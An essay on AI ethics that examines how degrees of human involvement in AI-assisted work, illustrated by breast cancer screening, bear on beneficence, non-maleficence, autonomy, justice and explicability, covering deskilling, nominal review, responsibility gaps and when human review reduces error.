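# How the degree of human involvement in AI-assisted work affects ethical principles

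## The five principles and the degrees of human involvement

The degree of human involvement in work assisted by artificial intelligence (AI) is how much of each task a person still does, checks or can overrule. It ranges from doing the whole task by hand to seeing no individual cases, and both extremes raise moral problems. Software left to run unsupervised may harm people through errors that nobody catches. People who insist on doing or re-checking everything may also cause harm, through delay, fatigue and mistakes that the software would have avoided. Five principles give people common terms for debating how much involvement is right: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability.

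### One task at five degrees

Breast cancer screening shows the whole range of human involvement within a single job. Screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, and radiologists decide from the images (mammograms) whether to recall a woman for further tests.

In Germany, people have traditionally done all of this. Two radiologists read each woman's four images independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If either finds something suspicious, they take the case to a conference with a head radiologist, and the programme recalls the woman only if the finding still looks suspicious afterwards. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that double reading doubles the labour in a workflow where the vast majority of examinations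 are negative.

At the next degree, AI advises. The software marks suspicious areas and attaches a risk score, and the radiologists use both to decide. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations and found two that worked this way, one in Spain and one in the United States. A more common arrangement replaces one of the two radiologists with the software and sends disagreements to another human reader. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* classes this arrangement as supportive, with the radiologist retaining authority, but the software does more than advise because its reading counts as one of the two.

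AI can also make decisions subject to human approval. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for women whose AI risk scores were in the top 1 per cent, recalling them unless the radiologist identified an obvious false positive. The radiologist still reviewed these cases but needed a reason only to stop a recall.

At the fourth degree, a human monitors the system and can intervene. Screening research has no clear example of this. The nearest is what Sossavi and colleagues call decision-referral triage, in which the software clears the examinations it rates as confidently normal, recalls those it rates as confidently abnormal, and passes the uncertain ones to radiologists. This would fit the fourth degree if a supervisor also watched the recall rate and could reverse the clearance of an examination.

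For a woman whose images the software has cleared, however, that workflow may already amount to the last degree, where no human sees the case. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) tested such a strategy in a Spanish trial with 31,301 women. The AI strategy classified low-risk examinations as normal without a radiologist and sent the rest to two readers with AI support. The investigators also ran ordinary double reading in parallel, so human readers still covered every woman in the trial, but they would not in routine use. The degree of human involvement therefore depends more on the case than on the system, as two women screened with the same software can receive very different amounts of human attention.

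Writers on AI governance usually describe these positions in terms of a "loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add "human-in-command" for whoever keeps ultimate authority over the system. A person with no part in the individual case is out of the loop, though human-factors researchers also use that phrase for operators who have lost track of an automated process and perform badly when they must take it over. These terms are useful but imprecise, since a radiologist who studies every image with AI marks beside it and one who clicks to confirm a verdict are both "in the loop".

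Numbered scales distinguish more degrees of human involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) covers agents, which are AI programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. Some such arrangement is hard to avoid with agents, since nobody can approve every action in a long task. The title uses "autonomy" to mean the machine's independence, although in ethics the word refers to people.

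### The principles and where they come from

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) developed the principles in *AI4People* by comparing six documents: the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, the second version of the engineering association IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, a House of Lords committee report and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and civil society groups. The documents contained 47 principles in total. Most fitted under the four principles that bioethicists had long used for medical treatment and research, and Floridi and colleagues added a fifth to cover the rest.

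Beneficence is the principle of doing good, which the documents express as well-being, the common good, human dignity or a sustainable planet. Non-maleficence is the principle of not causing harm. The two are distinct because the same action can do good and cause harm. A screening programme, for example, might find more cancers overall while harming some healthy women with needless recalls. The six documents focus on privacy and security under non-maleficence, and Floridi and colleagues note that the texts leave unclear whether developers or the technology must be kept from doing harm. They want the principle to cover both, and to include accidental as well as deliberate harm.

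In medicine, autonomy is a person's right to decide about their own treatment. AI complicates this because people willingly hand some of their decisions over to it. Floridi and colleagues therefore define autonomy as a balance between the power people keep and the power they delegate, where people choose what to delegate and can take it back. Justice concerns distribution, and across the six documents it covers using AI to remove unfair discrimination, sharing AI's benefits, and preventing new harms such as damage to existing systems of mutual support.

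Explicability, the added principle, combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). Floridi and colleagues argue that the other four principles depend on it. People need some understanding of what a system does to tell whether it does good or harm, and they need to know how it would act in their place to decide sensibly whether to delegate to it. They also cannot obtain justice after a bad outcome unless a person or organisation is accountable for it.

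None of these definitions specifies how much humans should be involved. Whether involvement is too little or too much depends on the principle and the task, and the same degree of involvement can serve one principle but not another. For example, letting software clear low-risk mammograms might serve beneficence by freeing scarce radiologists for difficult cases, but fall short on explicability if no one can tell a woman why her cancer was missed.

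Floridi and colleagues also describe three ways a society can go wrong with AI. It can underuse AI, missing its benefits out of fear, ignorance or overreaction, which they compare to the public backlash against genetically modified crops. It can overuse AI inadvertently, as when misaligned incentives lead an organisation to delegate decisions that people should have kept. It can also misuse AI deliberately, from email scams to cyber-warfare. Floridi and colleagues warn that fear of overuse and misuse can cause underuse. Overuse corresponds only roughly to too little human involvement, and underuse to too much, because a hospital can run AI on every image and still have two radiologists read each one. In human-factors research, "misuse" instead means relying too heavily on an automated aid, and "disuse" means ignoring it.

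### How involvement goes wrong

Several failures come from too little human involvement, or from involvement that has declined even though a person still reviews the work. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice against contrary evidence, or to miss what the system failed to flag. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she recognises a marked spot as a harmless cyst from earlier images but recalls the patient anyway because the software's score is high. She makes an error of omission if the software leaves a tumour unmarked and she misses it because she trusts the software. Over-reliance is a broader term for accepting AI output when it is wrong, whatever the reason. Neither automation bias nor over-reliance can occur when no human sees the case, but then nobody is there to catch the machine's mistakes.

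The other failures on this side build up over months or years. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) define deskilling as the loss of skills a professional once had, typically because technology has reduced how often they practise them. In a clinic, this happens as doctors move from diagnosing patients to validating the AI's recommendations. Upskilling inhibition affects trainees, who never acquire the skill because the AI supplies the answers to the cases they would have learned from. Some of the articles that Natali and colleagues reviewed treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling, while others treat it as the result. Both could be true, since a doctor who has lost the skill to check the AI's output has little option but to rely on it. Judging each delegation separately can miss deskilling, because each may be sensible and together they may still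 leave a hospital with nobody who can read an image when the software fails.

Too much human involvement also causes failures. Under-reliance is rejecting AI output when it is right. An override is a human decision that replaces the AI's recommendation, and it is a harmful override when the human's decision is worse. People are given this power so that they can correct the AI's errors, but it does harm when they have the final say on decisions the AI makes better. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that an added layer of review can also slow decisions in medical emergencies, where delay may injure the patient.

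Reviewer overload occurs when an organisation sends people more cases or alerts than they can examine carefully, so that too much human involvement leads to too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, which decays into rubber-stamping when the volume of cases is high. A manager who responds to an AI error by requiring a signature on every output may therefore reduce the scrutiny each output receives.

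### Why a signature is not involvement

That decay leads to nominal review, in which a person approves a decision without the time, knowledge or authority to change it. Formally, this looks like the third degree, where AI decides subject to approval, because someone opens each case and a name appears on each record. But involvement means doing the work, checking it or being able to overrule it. None of these applies to a nominal reviewer, so in practice the case is at the fifth degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this problem, which it calls "meaningless approvals", among the open questions for its approver role.

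*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met. Causal power is the ability to influence the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes as knowing the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their consequences. Self-control covers acting on one's own decisions and staying attentive to the work. Fitting intentions means being willing to make the effort the role demands. A radiologist who may reject a recall but has ten seconds per image has formal causal power but poor epistemic access. A radiologist who has ample time but whose objections the clinic ignores lacks causal power.

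These conditions concern the quality of human involvement rather than its amount. One reader who takes the time to form a view before seeing the AI score may contribute more than two who confirm it. Delegation does not always reduce what people can do, and Floridi and colleagues deny that human agency and delegation to machines are zero-sum. The knowledge and power an overseer needs also vary with the context, so a routine that is effective in one setting can be meaningless in another.

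Nominal review also matters for accountability. *Don't blame me* (2026), which discusses an experiment on human oversight, explains that moral responsibility typically requires that a person's actions contributed to the outcome and that the person understood the situation. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Their feelings do not settle who was responsible, but they are consistent with the view that a reviewer without real choice is a poor candidate for blame.

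### Workers, the people affected, and overlapping principles

AI-assisted work involves both the worker who uses the AI and the person affected, such as the patient, applicant, defendant or citizen the work is about. Floridi and colleagues make a similar distinction when they ask whether humanity is the patient receiving the treatment of AI or the doctor prescribing it, and answer that people can be either, depending on circumstances. Involving the worker more does not necessarily give the person affected more say. In the mammogram example, a clinic may give its radiologists complete freedom to overrule the software and never tell the women that software took part. Anyone who claims that "human control" protects autonomy should therefore specify whose autonomy it protects.

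Practitioners also do not sort their concerns as neatly as the five definitions suggest. Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* that "a tidy principle-based framework is an illusion". They report on AIOLIA, an EU-funded project in which academic and industrial partners worked through six uses of AI, including medical imaging, safety analysis for cars, the detection of illegal content and therapy with deepfakes. The partners arrived at 12 principles and broke them into 37 components. The car-safety engineers treated human oversight as a principle and placed accountability under it, while the medical partners placed human oversight under accountability. In other use cases, human oversight was part of user safety and of avoiding over-reliance and deskilling. Privacy came under non-maleficence in medical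 imaging and under autonomy in deepfake therapy.

Six cases is a small sample, and the method may have produced some of the overlap, because the project's template called for at least three components under every principle. The basic observation still holds, and it also applies to the failures defined above. Deskilling threatens a radiologist's autonomy, because someone who can no longer read an image unaided cannot really choose to disagree with the software. The same loss of skill is a matter of non-maleficence because it can harm a patient whose scan arrives when the software fails, and it becomes a matter of justice if only wealthy hospitals can afford to keep their radiologists in practice.

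## Arguments from autonomy and explicability

### Deciding what to delegate

Floridi and colleagues treat autonomy as a balance between the decision-making power people keep and the power they delegate, so an AI can make some decisions without violating it. In their "decide-to-delegate" model, people may hand a decision to a machine when something else, such as better results, outweighs the loss of control. The delegation must stay reversible, as it does for a pilot who can switch off the autopilot and regain full control of the aircraft.

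Under this model, no degree of human involvement is right or wrong in itself. A radiologist who chooses to let software clear low-risk mammograms exercises her autonomy, while one who must read them all because a rule forbids delegation has less autonomy in this respect, even though she does more of the work. Floridi and colleagues similarly argue that setting an alarm clock, a form of "self-nudging", preserves a person's autonomy because she chose to bind her later self.

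The model is less clear about who "people" are. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity to decide is unequal across society, and in a workplace the person who delegates a task is often not the person who used to do it. For example, a hospital board might buy software that takes over some of a radiologist's reading. Humans made that decision and can reverse it, but the radiologist did not make it herself.

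### When nobody can take the task back

Deskilling can defeat autonomy even when people freely delegated every task, because they may no longer be able to do the tasks themselves. Switching off an autopilot, for example, helps only if the pilot can fly. Floridi and colleagues require that people can override a delegation "in principle", which a working off-switch would satisfy. The argument from deskilling is that autonomy also requires the ability to do so in practice.

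*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around this difference between having the option to take back control and having the capacity to use it. The capacity has two parts: a person's present readiness to think a case through for herself, which varies over minutes or hours, and her underlying competence, which grows with practice and declines with disuse over weeks to years. A reviewer swamped with AI output can recover her readiness by pausing the output and working through the case alone, but a pause doesn't help if she no longer knows how to do the work.

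Margondai and colleagues accept that people can relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, but in aviation or emergency medicine they need the skill before they have time to retrain.

Another reply is that losing a skill can itself be a reasonable choice. Few drivers, for example, feel less free because they cannot shoe a horse. Margondai and colleagues distinguish rational delegation from what they call preference inversion, in which a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task to the required standard, and discounts or denies the loss. By this distinction, someone who knows what she has given up is being efficient. That seems right, but such knowledge is hard to get, because people rarely discover how well they work unaided until something forces them to try. Also, not everyone needs to keep the skill. A hospital that keeps a few radiologists in regular unaided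 practice can still take the task back, even if most of its staff individually cannot.

Another objection is that people had similar worries about earlier technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations feared the printing press and the calculator. Margondai and colleagues answer that AI differs in three ways. It can replace judgement rather than a bounded function such as arithmetic, companies often design it to maximize use, and personalized systems learn about their users while the users practise less. These differences apply to general-purpose assistants but are weaker for much workplace software. A program that scores mammograms does one bounded task, and there is no reason to design it to keep the radiologist engaged, so the case against it has to rest on the importance of the skill it replaces.

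The theory also predicts that unaided ability should hold up for a while as delegation accumulates, then drop sharply. If ability instead declines steadily, the prediction is wrong and there is no threshold to watch for. There is little evidence so far. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concern AI, and those rely heavily on self-reports.

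### What delegation leaves people to do

A worker's autonomy depends on both the work she hands over and the work she keeps. In *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, Bankins and Formosa (2023) examine this using the same five principles. They define meaningful work as work that a person sees as having worth, significance or a higher purpose, and divide it into five dimensions: doing whole tasks rather than fragments, using and developing skills, benefiting others, autonomy, and belonging. They then consider how three paths by which employers introduce AI affect each dimension.

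On the first path, AI replaces some tasks while the worker stays in roughly the same process. The effect depends on what the worker loses and gains. Software that sorts email probably takes little away from the worker and frees some time. But shortlisting job applicants can be a large and skilled part of a recruiter's job, and a recruiter who gives it up for routine work loses skill and influence. Bankins and Formosa also discuss AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Scientists whose experiments it replaces may gain if they move on to equally demanding parts of disease research, although they may lose the use of a skill that took years to master.

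The second path is "tending the machine", where AI creates new work for people who look after it. Bankins and Formosa separate managing the machine from minding it. Managing includes training the system, explaining its output to others, handling exceptions and coordinating whole processes. This work tends to be varied and skilled, and it promotes autonomy if workers have some control over how they do it. Minding means preparing data or checking outputs, often in small, disconnected tasks that companies outsource to low-paid workers.

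On the third path, AI amplifies what the worker already does. Corti, a system for emergency call centres, analyses callers' answers, assesses how serious the case is and recommends actions to the operator, who still handles the call. Better information can help workers pursue their own aims more effectively, so Bankins and Formosa expect this path to support their autonomy.

On this view, autonomy is self-rule, which takes more than freedom from interference. Under the competency condition, a person needs the skills and capacities to govern herself, which deskilling undermines. Under the authenticity condition, her aims must be her own and not the product of oppression, manipulation or coercion. Surveillance undermines authenticity, for example when software scores how engaged people look in online meetings and they start performing for it. Managing the machine can also undermine autonomy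 if the AI filters what the manager sees, because she then exercises her judgement on a selection she did not make.

The framework shows why keeping a person in the loop may do little for her autonomy. Someone who verifies AI outputs all day is involved in every case, yet Bankins and Formosa class this as minding, the path they consider worst for meaningful work. They accept that creating such jobs can still be justified if gains elsewhere outweigh the harm. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer its predictions for others to test. It covers only narrow AI, which replaces specific tasks. Agents that carry out long sequences of steps would push more of a job onto the tending path, making it even more important whether people are managing or minding.

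### Moral deskilling

Some of the skills at stake are moral. In *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, Green defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions due to a lack of experience and practice. The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who developed it in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) for soldiers who supervise autonomous weapons. The reasoning applies wherever people oversee decisions they no longer make.

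Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practice. People become honest, for example, by telling the truth in many situations until they can judge when, how and to whom to tell it. This moral skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient, since a person may know what is right and fail to do it. If machines take over the decisions about when and how to use force, soldiers no longer get the practice, so they lose the skill and, with it, the basis for virtue.

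Vallor argues that keeping a human supervisor does not solve this, because a supervisor deserves the authority to override a decision only if she has expertise in making decisions of that kind. She gets that expertise by making them repeatedly, learning from mistakes and being corrected by people who already have it. Once machines make the decisions, new supervisors cannot gain this expertise. Supervision is also hard in practice because some systems leave only a fraction of a second for a veto, one person may supervise dozens or hundreds of machines, and automation bias inclines people to defer to the computer.

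Vallor holds that the loss would matter even if machines made better decisions than soldiers, just as it would be regrettable if humans could no longer make beautiful objects, however good the factory versions were. This argument will not persuade readers who judge decisions only by their results. But the point about supervisors should still concern them, because a supervisor who cannot recognise a bad decision cannot prevent it.

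Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that the argument treats military virtue as a separate kind of virtue that only war can teach. If that were true, elected civilians would have no standing to judge an army's conduct. Hovd takes up one of Vallor's own examples, Hugh Thompson, the helicopter officer who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Thompson's courage did not come only from war, since he had grown up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been active in his church and the Boy Scouts. Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause moral deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stunting individuals.

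The objection works better for some decisions than for others. Someone with a decent upbringing can recognise a massacre without having supervised many strikes. But judging whether a counter-attack is proportionate, or whether a borderline job applicant deserves an interview, takes familiarity with similar cases, which good character does not provide. Vallor also treats deskilling as an empirical question that depends on context. She suggests automating only decisions that humans consistently make badly, and using AI elsewhere to give people better information and feedback on their choices.

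### When more involvement means less autonomy

Although the arguments so far have favoured keeping people involved, compulsory involvement can also violate autonomy if autonomy includes the freedom to delegate. For example, an insurance clerk might have to confirm every claim that software approves. After checking thousands, she trusts the software on small claims and would rather spend the time on disputed ones. The rule overrides her judgement about her own work and makes her monitor the software. If her review is only nominal, the rule reduces her autonomy without protecting anyone.

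Still, the clerk is delegating decisions about other people's money. Autonomy at work covers how one does the job, but not what risks claimants should run. If her checks catch errors that would hurt claimants, her preference for delegation should count for little.

Professionals can also be too involved from a patient's point of view. Suppose that software recommends monitoring a slow-growing tumour and the patient, who understands how reliable the software is and what surgery involves, agrees. Her surgeon overrides the recommendation and offers only an operation. A human has the final say, but the patient has lost the option she wanted. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that autonomy in medical ethics guards against undue paternalism. Overriding a computer does not make a paternalistic decision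 more acceptable.

An override can also protect the patient's autonomy if it serves the patient's own aims. For example, software that ranks treatments by expected survival may recommend aggressive therapy to someone who cares more about comfort in her last months. A doctor who overrides that recommendation is acting on her wishes. A doctor can still refuse to give a treatment that the patient wants but the doctor believes is harmful. In that case, the doctor should tell the patient that the software's recommendation differed from the doctor's and let her seek another opinion.

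The worker's autonomy can therefore conflict with that of the person affected. A radiologist may want to delegate low-risk images to software while some of the women want a human to read theirs. Or radiologists may insist on reading everything while women who would accept the software's verdict wait longer for results. Porter and colleagues' framework for engineers and regulators applies respect for autonomy to everyone a system affects, and defines it as respect for people's capacity to live and act by their own reasons and motives. It holds that justice requires an equitable balance of benefits, remaining risks and constraints on autonomy, and that a use of AI is ethically acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably object to it.

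That test identifies whose claims to weigh, but not how heavily. The woman's claim concerns her own body, whereas the radiologist has discretion over the image largely for the woman's benefit. When they disagree about how to handle the case, the woman's informed preference should therefore normally count for more. The worker's claim is stronger over the conditions of her own work, such as surveillance or pressure to sign what she believes is wrong. Bankins and Formosa describe a call centre that uses AI to evaluate every call, which gives quality staff useful information but may subject operators to intrusive monitoring. Better service for callers would not by itself make this fair to the operators.

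### Intelligibility, and whether tools need it

People who don't know how a machine would make a decision can only guess whether to delegate it. How a system should be explained depends on who needs to understand it. A radiologist needs to know when imaging software tends to fail, while a woman whose cancer it missed wants to know why. Floridi and colleagues recommend that people be able to get a factual, direct and clear explanation of socially significant decisions.

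Adding a human to AI-assisted work does not automatically provide an explanation. A radiologist who confirms a score she cannot interpret gives the patient no more explanation than the software alone would. Bankins and Formosa note that workers who rely heavily on opaque systems may feel incompetent, especially when others expect them to explain the output. More explanation can also hinder judgement. Margondai and colleagues draw on earlier modelling work in which explanations take up the attention people need for judgement. Experiments have also tested whether explanations help people reject wrong advice.

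Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that explicability should be demanded of a particular decision or action, not of the entity that makes it. A bank that refuses a loan owes the applicant an explanation because of what the refusal does to her, whether a person or a program made the decision. Many uses of AI carry so little risk that nobody needs an explanation, and requiring one would needlessly sacrifice their benefits.

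The "catch", Robbins argues, is that requiring AI to be explicable would make it redundant. An explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. If we learn that a program refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, we can judge the refusal only if we already have a view on whether postcodes may count. But if we know all the acceptable considerations, we could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

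The first part of the objection is largely convincing. It improves the argument about human involvement by shifting the focus from whether a human took part to whether anyone can justify the result, and by holding unaided human decisions to the same standard. But it may seem to excuse opaque tools more than it does. If a bank decides 10,000 applications with one program and owes each applicant an explanation, it has to understand the program. A human loan officer's reasoning is also partly hidden, but others can question her and examine her training and instructions.

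The catch is weaker because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A hospital may use machine learning because it doesn't know every pattern that indicates a tumour, but it knows that the make of the X-ray machine should not count. An explanation showing that the AI relied on the make of the machine would be useful, and the hospital would still need the AI to find patterns it doesn't know.

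*AI and explainability, a non-problem?*, a short discussion of Robbins from the Norwegian university OsloMet, sets out the opposing intuition that no one can meaningfully hold a decision-maker accountable without an explanation. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want and recommends evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes instead. Outcomes can show that a lender treats one group worse than another, but they are less useful to an applicant who suspects a mistake in her own file, since a system with an excellent record may still have got her case wrong. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives reasons to require explainability.

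### The responsibility gap

A system can be perfectly intelligible without anyone accepting responsibility for it, so intelligibility does not guarantee accountability. A company can also accept full liability for an opaque system.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm but no person can appropriately be held responsible. We normally hold the operator responsible because she knows how the machine behaves and can control it, or the manufacturer if the machine is faulty. A system that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither could predict or control. If it then injures someone, it seems unfair to blame either of them, and blaming the machine achieves nothing.

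Requiring a human to approve each decision ensures that someone is responsible only if the approver has the knowledge and control whose absence created the responsibility gap. Otherwise, the organisation can blame the approver for decisions that no one is responsible for.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this outcome after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for an accident she had little power to prevent, protecting the technology's reputation.

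One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also put off dealing with a pipe that had been clogging for weeks. Early news reports, drawing on official statements, still focused on human error.

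The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in the Atlantic in 2009, shows how people can be blamed for errors that deskilling may have helped cause. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly, and some accounts cite deskilling as a main reason they could not recover from the stall. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, which left only the crew to blame. American aviation rules likewise make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much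 of the flying the software does.

Blame for an accident does not always fall on the human operator. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction and that months of investigation had already identified the manufacturer's fault when the story became public. She expects crumple zones to form mainly immediately after publicised accidents.

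These are a few well-known cases, and Elish studies public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. The operators were also partly to blame, since their actions contributed to the accidents. The cases support the narrower claim that having a human at the controls can draw attention away from the designers, managers and regulators who decided what that human could see and do.

In both offices and clinics, automation bias and nominal review put people's names on decisions they did not assess. If a caseworker approves a benefit decision in twenty seconds and the claimant later asks why she lost her money, the caseworker can only repeat the software's recommendation, because she never formed her own view. She bears some of the blame if she had time to form one but deferred out of habit, but most of it belongs to her employer if a quota allowed only twenty seconds per case. The file looks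 the same in both cases, so a signature alone cannot show who should be held responsible for the decision.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that humans have meaningful control over an automated system when the system meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The system includes staff and procedures as well as software. Suppose the people running a screening programme consider it worse to miss a fast-growing cancer than to recall a healthy woman. The programme meets the condition if its recall decisions reflect that priority and change when the circumstances call for it.

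The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognizes her moral responsibility for its effects. A reviewer who signs off without understanding the software does not meet this condition.

Neither condition requires a human to approve each case. A programme that clears low-risk mammograms automatically could meet both if its clinical director understood the error rates, set the threshold for good reasons and accepted responsibility for missed cancers, while a programme in which a radiologist confirms every result could meet neither. This makes the account more useful than a rule about where in the process a human must be involved, but it also has difficulties. Tracking does not settle whose reasons should prevail when a hospital wants lower costs and patients want more caution.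 Tracing requires understanding and moral awareness, but an organisation could satisfy it on paper by training a junior employee to understand a system she has no power to change, leaving her as a moral crumple zone who takes the blame for failures she could not prevent.

Margondai and colleagues propose a safeguard against this. In their model, responsibility passes to the human who takes over from the AI only if she has the capacity to exercise control. Otherwise she shares it with the developers, the organisation that deployed the system and those who authorised its use. They recommend that employers monitor the abilities of operators of high-risk systems over time, and that accident investigators check whether the conditions for taking control existed before blaming the person closest to the accident. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to measure the required capacity.

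The rule need not excuse professionals who let their skills lapse and then plead incapacity when something goes wrong. People ordinarily hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash he could no longer avoid, because he chose to drink. A doctor who skipped the unaided practice her hospital offered would be responsible for the same reason. If the hospital offered none and sent every image through the software, she could not have kept her skill, and responsibility would lie mainly with the managers who arranged the work that way.

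## Arguments from harm and justice

### When review reduces error

An organisation can settle who is responsible for each decision and still make bad decisions. Non-maleficence and beneficence concern whether human review improves outcomes for the people affected. Under the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition (EDPS, 2025), effective oversight must have a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

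Suppose that an AI system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision. She catches and reverses a share c of the wrong ones, but she also overrides a share w of the correct ones. After review, the remaining errors are the AI's errors that she missed, e(1 − c), and the errors that she introduced, (1 − e)w. The error rate is therefore

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

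Without review, the error rate would be e. Review lowers it only if the share of decisions the reviewer corrects, e·c, is greater than the share she changes from right to wrong, (1 − e)·w.

In an invented example, the AI errs in 10 per cent of 10,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the 1,000 errors (600) but wrongly overrides 4 per cent of the 9,000 correct decisions (360). That leaves 760 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 10 to 7.6 per cent.

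Suppose that a better AI errs in only 5 per cent of cases and the same reviewer works as before. She corrects 300 errors but wrongly changes 380 correct decisions, so the error rate rises from 5 to 5.8 per cent. Her break-even point is w/(w + c), or 6.25 per cent, and any AI with a lower error rate does better without her. Deskilling can have the same effect even if the AI does not change. If the reviewer of the original system loses practice and catches only 30 per cent of its errors, she corrects 300 decisions but still wrongly changes 360, and the error rate rises from 10 to 10.6 per cent.

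These results treat c and w as fixed, but both depend on how readily the reviewer overrides the AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight as signal detection, where the "signal" is a faulty output. Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones separately from how much evidence she wants before she objects. Suppose her ability stays the same but she wants more evidence, so that she wrongly overrides only 1 per cent of correct decisions. On the theory's standard model, she would still catch about 37 per cent of errors and would lower the better AI's error rate from 5 to about 4.1 per cent. The harm from reviewing a better AI therefore comes from overriding it as readily as its less accurate predecessor, not from the improvement in the AI itself.

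People do adjust to some extent. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled items missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. If reviewers behave the same way, both c and w fall as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) emphasises the misses and argues that the cost of verifying highly accurate output can rise. But fewer false alarms make review more useful, so an organisation has to measure both rates to know whether its review still helps.

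### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally, but in screening a missed cancer is usually much worse than a needless recall. The reviewer who corrects 300 errors and introduces 380 still reduces total harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, at least 1.3 times as serious as the ones she introduces. A reviewer can also reduce the number of errors but increase total harm, if she prevents many needless recalls but dismisses a few real tumours.

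It is also easy to overestimate c. A doctor who is right in 90 per cent of cases alone will not necessarily catch 90 per cent of the AI's errors, because both may struggle with the same images. If she would misread every image the AI misreads, she will catch none of its errors. Seeing the AI's answer can make this worse. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people shown a model's top two answers improved significantly only where the model was right. Reviewers are more likely to catch errors when they have information the AI lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that child-welfare call workers, who had other sources of information, were more likely to override a risk score when it was badly wrong.

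Review also costs money, delays decisions and uses hours that might have gone to another patient. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI improves, because they must put effort into checking outputs that are almost always correct. An organisation may then rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

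Finally, an error rate does not account for the number of decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications. Harmful approvals rise by half, even though each decision is more likely to be correct.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The most serious omission is the rare failure that only a practised human could handle. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator must then monitor the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

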